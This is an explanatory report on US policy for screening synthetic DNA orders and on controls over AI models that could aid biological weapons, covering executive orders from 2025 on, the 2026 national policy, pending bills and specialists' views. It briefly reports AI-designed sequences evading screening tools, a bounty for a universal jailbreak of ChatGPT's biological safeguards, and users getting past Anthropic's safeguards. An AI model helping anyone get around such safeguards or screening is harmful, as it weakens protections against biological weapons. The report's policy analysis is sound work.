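
Americans for Responsible Innovation replies in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that free, open-source software has made compliance much cheaper and that a universal rule would remove the advantage of not screening. It cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how much screening reduces that likelihood, and nobody knows either number with much confidence. The point about software is stronger but incomplete, because somebody qualified still has to investigate the orders that free tools flag.

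Large companies can take on that work more easily. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules could entrench the biggest providers, and suggest that a competitive market in outside screening services would let smaller providers comply without building their own systems.

### The limits of matching against known agents

EBRC's participants thought that matching orders to a list of regulated agents probably works well enough for viruses but works less well for bacteria and fungi. Most sequences from regulated bacteria and fungi pose no hazard, and many sequences from unregulated organisms can do significant harm. The September exemptions addressed the first problem, and the wider definition planned for October 2026 would have addressed the second.

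But the wider definition required someone to decide which sequences were dangerous. When EBRC asked 40 participants what should count most, they scored the scale and type of harm highest, at 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5. Agreeing on a list was harder, because the government had neither the mandate nor the money to maintain a central database, and software companies had spent years building their own. A thorough public list might also help an attacker. Participants considered the shorter window feasible but feared that it would harm the young industry that stores computer data in DNA.

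AI design tools make matching even harder. Epstein and colleagues report that in October 2025 a team including Microsoft researchers showed that AI-designed sequences could evade some screening tools, and helped develop a patch that left only 3 percent undetected. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of four recently patched tools reliably detected AI-altered sequences in stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, and that upgrades improved the other two.

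An altered sequence must also still produce a working protein. NIST made AI-designed versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory and found that those with a predicted structure close to the original did not always keep its function. This gives screeners some margin for error, which will shrink as design tools improve.

*Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that screening gradually move from matching sequences towards predicting what they do. It says that before prediction can replace matching, the field needs standard definitions of dangerous functions and more experiments showing which sequences have them.

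## Responses from 2025 on: what was revoked, what was kept and who argued for it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He gave the same date in a message to Congress that March, printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025). Epstein and colleagues give the date as 23 January, perhaps because Trump signed a separate order on AI that day.

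Executive Order 14148 cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. In its opening section, Trump accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and then turned to diversity programmes and immigration. He gave his reasons concerning AI three days later in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), where he credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A White House fact sheet added that Biden's AI order had placed needless burdens on AI companies and threatened innovation.

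These are arguments against regulating AI developers in general. They do not address whether the government should know the results of red-teaming on biological weapons, which was a small part of what companies had to report. They are even less relevant to DNA screening, which put no duties on AI companies. Trump ordered a stricter version of the screening within four months.

### What remained of the duties on AI developers

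The revocation of Biden's order ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect reports, while its proposed rule requiring quarterly reports was still a draft. Executive Order 14179 directed senior advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, according to the text in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The Defense Production Act remained law, so a later president could try to use it to require the reports again.

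The Trump administration kept voluntary testing of AI models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers.

Congress did not replace the reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, found that no federal law had established broad regulatory authority over AI. Federal oversight of dangerous biology also mostly excludes software. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy for stopping high-risk life-sciences research. It applies when scientists plan to make certain dangerous agents they designed on a computer. But it does not prohibit purely computational work, including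 developing design software, unless that work involves an entity of concern, such as a country the government distrusts.

Some states went further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law uses the same general threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, but has no lower threshold for biological models, so it would not cover a protein model the size of ESM3. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

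Otherwise, developers largely set their own rules. The Congressional Research Service describes a governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026, and a competition offering up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that some people had evaded its safeguards, including those meant to block users in certain regions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not allege that they meant harm. The episode is weak evidence of an attack risk, but it shows that determined users can get past a company's controls.

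### A new order on screening, and a missed deadline

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. Much of it concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. It also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework.

Trump's new order kept Biden's central idea of using research funding to get providers to adopt screening, and some of his wording, including "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable." Trump added enforcement terms and asked for a strategy, due by November 2025, to extend screening to research without federal funding. EBRC (2025), the research consortium that had helped NIST consult the industry, strongly supported this approach and wanted NIST to have a funded role in it.

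The AI Action Plan of July 2025 took the same position. It called for requiring all institutions that receive federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary attestation. It also proposed a way for providers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. The same plan loosened controls on AI developers while tightening them on DNA synthesis.

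OSTP missed its deadline of 3 August 2025. Neither the new framework nor the strategy for private research had appeared when Epstein and colleagues published their history in June 2026. Mehta and Hopkins write that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled important biosecurity work at HHS, though they do not link the cuts to this delay. Also in June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether it planned to tighten the synthesis rules and whether it needed new powers from Congress to do so.

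Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in July 2025 about "policy whiplash between administrations". It was concerned that providers would invest less in screening if each new president might change the rules, and it wanted Congress to write the funding condition into law.

### Whether the 2024 framework still applied

The framework's funding condition was due to start on 26 April 2025, nine days before Trump ordered OSTP to replace the framework. Mehta and Hopkins think its status was already uncertain, since Trump had revoked the order that created it.

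Epstein and colleagues say that Executive Order 14292 rescinded the framework. If so, the voluntary 2023 HHS guidance would appear to have remained in effect. But some researchers told Epstein's team they thought the framework had replaced the HHS guidance, which would have left no federal guidance.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security read the order differently. Its FAQ for researchers and providers pointed out that the order called for the framework to be revised or replaced but did not explicitly rescind it. In mid-2026, its guide for providers, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, still described the six actions as required. Rutgers University likewise told its scientists in 2025 that they had to follow the framework.

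Federal notices settled little. ASPR announced on its page for the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework, and promised an update once the new one was ready. That notice was still there in September 2026. The National Institutes of Health listed kinds of gain-of-function research in its *Implementation Update* on the May order and promised more information, including on halts to research.

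The Johns Hopkins reading fits the order's wording better, because an instruction to replace a rule does not normally cancel it before a replacement is issued. But the difference may have been small in practice, since nobody checked the framework's attestations and its penalties were unclear.

The second stage, with its 50-nucleotide window and wider definition of sequences of concern, was due to take effect on 13 October 2026, but there is little sign that it did. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes both stages only as "planned", and the White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the second stage was due.

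### The 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and anyone they pass that funding to, to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from "Adherent Suppliers".

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | Signs its own attestation | Meets federal standards, including use of a screener that NIST has verified |
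| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer checks the buyer; screening inside the machine planned from October 2026 | Machine refuses any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions |
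| Penalties | Unclear | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| Start | April 2025, with a second stage in October 2026 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |

A screener is a system or service that compares orders with known sequences of concern. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, describes each party's role. NIST writes the standards and tests screeners against them. Suppliers send their orders to a verified screener, check their customers and report flagged orders. HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep a public list of qualifying suppliers, so scientists can look up a company instead of evaluating its screening themselves.

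According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). NIST now has the mandate for a central database that EBRC's participants had found lacking, but the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

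NIST must also red-team both screeners and suppliers, and these tests could cover a company's staff as well as its software. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to the FBI or other authorities, so reporting will no longer depend entirely on the seller.

One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, and compliance will affect federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university with hundreds of grants therefore has a strong reason to control how its laboratories buy DNA. But because the penalties are so severe, an agency may hesitate to cut off a large university over one laboratory's use of the wrong supplier.

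### What biosecurity specialists made of it

*Science* magazine interviewed three specialists about the policy, and Wang (2026) summarised their views for readers in China in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worried that NIST had a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the scientists behind the disputed May 2024 test of 38 DNA suppliers, expected the policy to make misuse harder but also to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers. His main technical concern was the 50-nucleotide floor, since an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so catching such a buyer would probably require the data sharing proposed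 in the AI Action Plan. Joining many short strands takes skill, so this route is more plausible for a trained biologist than for a novice.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out gaps in the policy. Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. The benchtop requirements apply only to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require this. Gronvall considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. She supported firm rules, although in 2010 she had welcomed the voluntary HHS guidance and argued against stricter oversight.

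She also worried that the policy applies only in the United States. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act is broader. It would make screening mandatory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever the customer is, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

### Buyers without federal money

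NTI's main criticism was that the policy, like the framework before it, does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The White House wrote that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but included no way to make that happen. A supplier that sells only to private buyers still has little reason to pay for screening.

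The public list of suppliers could make this gap easier to exploit. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, one of which is that at least some uncertainty remains about which providers might let a dangerous order through. Honest scientists need to know which companies qualify, but an attacker could use the same list to narrow the search to companies missing from it. Some of those companies may screen carefully anyway, so a company's absence would not prove it is lax. A universal requirement would largely remove the problem.

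Many people had asked Congress for such a requirement before the policy appeared. An open letter urged legislators to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates it to the evening of 3 June. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the letter. Its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. Other signatories included Endy, the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins, and executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies.

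They had different reasons for wanting a law. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, signed because she thought AI was spreading laboratory knowledge faster than safeguards could adapt. She noted that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory skills. Jason Gammack, Ansa's chief executive, called for one federal standard with real enforcement instead of a patchwork of state laws in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Differing state laws were a realistic prospect, since legislators in New York and California had introduced their own screening bills. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued for a law on grounds of economic competitiveness.

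Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen for sequences of concern and verify its customers. The Commerce Department would compile the list of sequences, paying special attention to those that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) presented the bill as building on both Biden's order and Trump's.

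H.R. 10197 is the corresponding House bill. NTI saw strengths in both bills and wanted their sponsors to combine them. In NTI's preferred version, Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences as well as natural ones.

Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote on 12 November 2026. NTI was aiming to have them enacted early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. Until Congress acts, a future president can revise the 2026 policy as easily as Trump replaced the framework.

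### Whether to regulate models as well

The AI executives who signed the open letter were asking for rules that would mainly bind other companies, which is a reason to read their support with some caution. But DNA makers, who would bear much of the cost, signed too. Anthropic also proposed duties for AI developers that same month. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company wanted governments to require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Biological weapons were one of the four risks Anthropic named. The proposal goes further than section 4.2 of Biden's order, which required only reports.

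*Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, also treats the two kinds of control together. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser. The report's chapter on prevention makes recommendations on general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening, and its appendices cover developers' liability and the Defense Production Act.

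The case for putting screening first is that it works regardless of which AI model, if any, the buyer used, and that it has bipartisan support. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but those people still need physical material.

Screening is less useful when an attacker does not need to order DNA, as Gronvall's examples show. It may also weaken as models get better at designing working sequences that screeners do not recognise.

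The added benefit of model controls therefore depends partly on how many plausible attacks would involve ordering DNA, and on how well screeners keep up with AI design. The 2026 policy will produce better evidence on the second question, because NIST must now test screeners and suppliers itself. No comparable federal requirement covers AI models. The Congressional Research Service lists a Senate bill, S. 3952, that would address the use of AI to develop biological and chemical threats, and notes that Congress could instead leave the matter to the executive branch.
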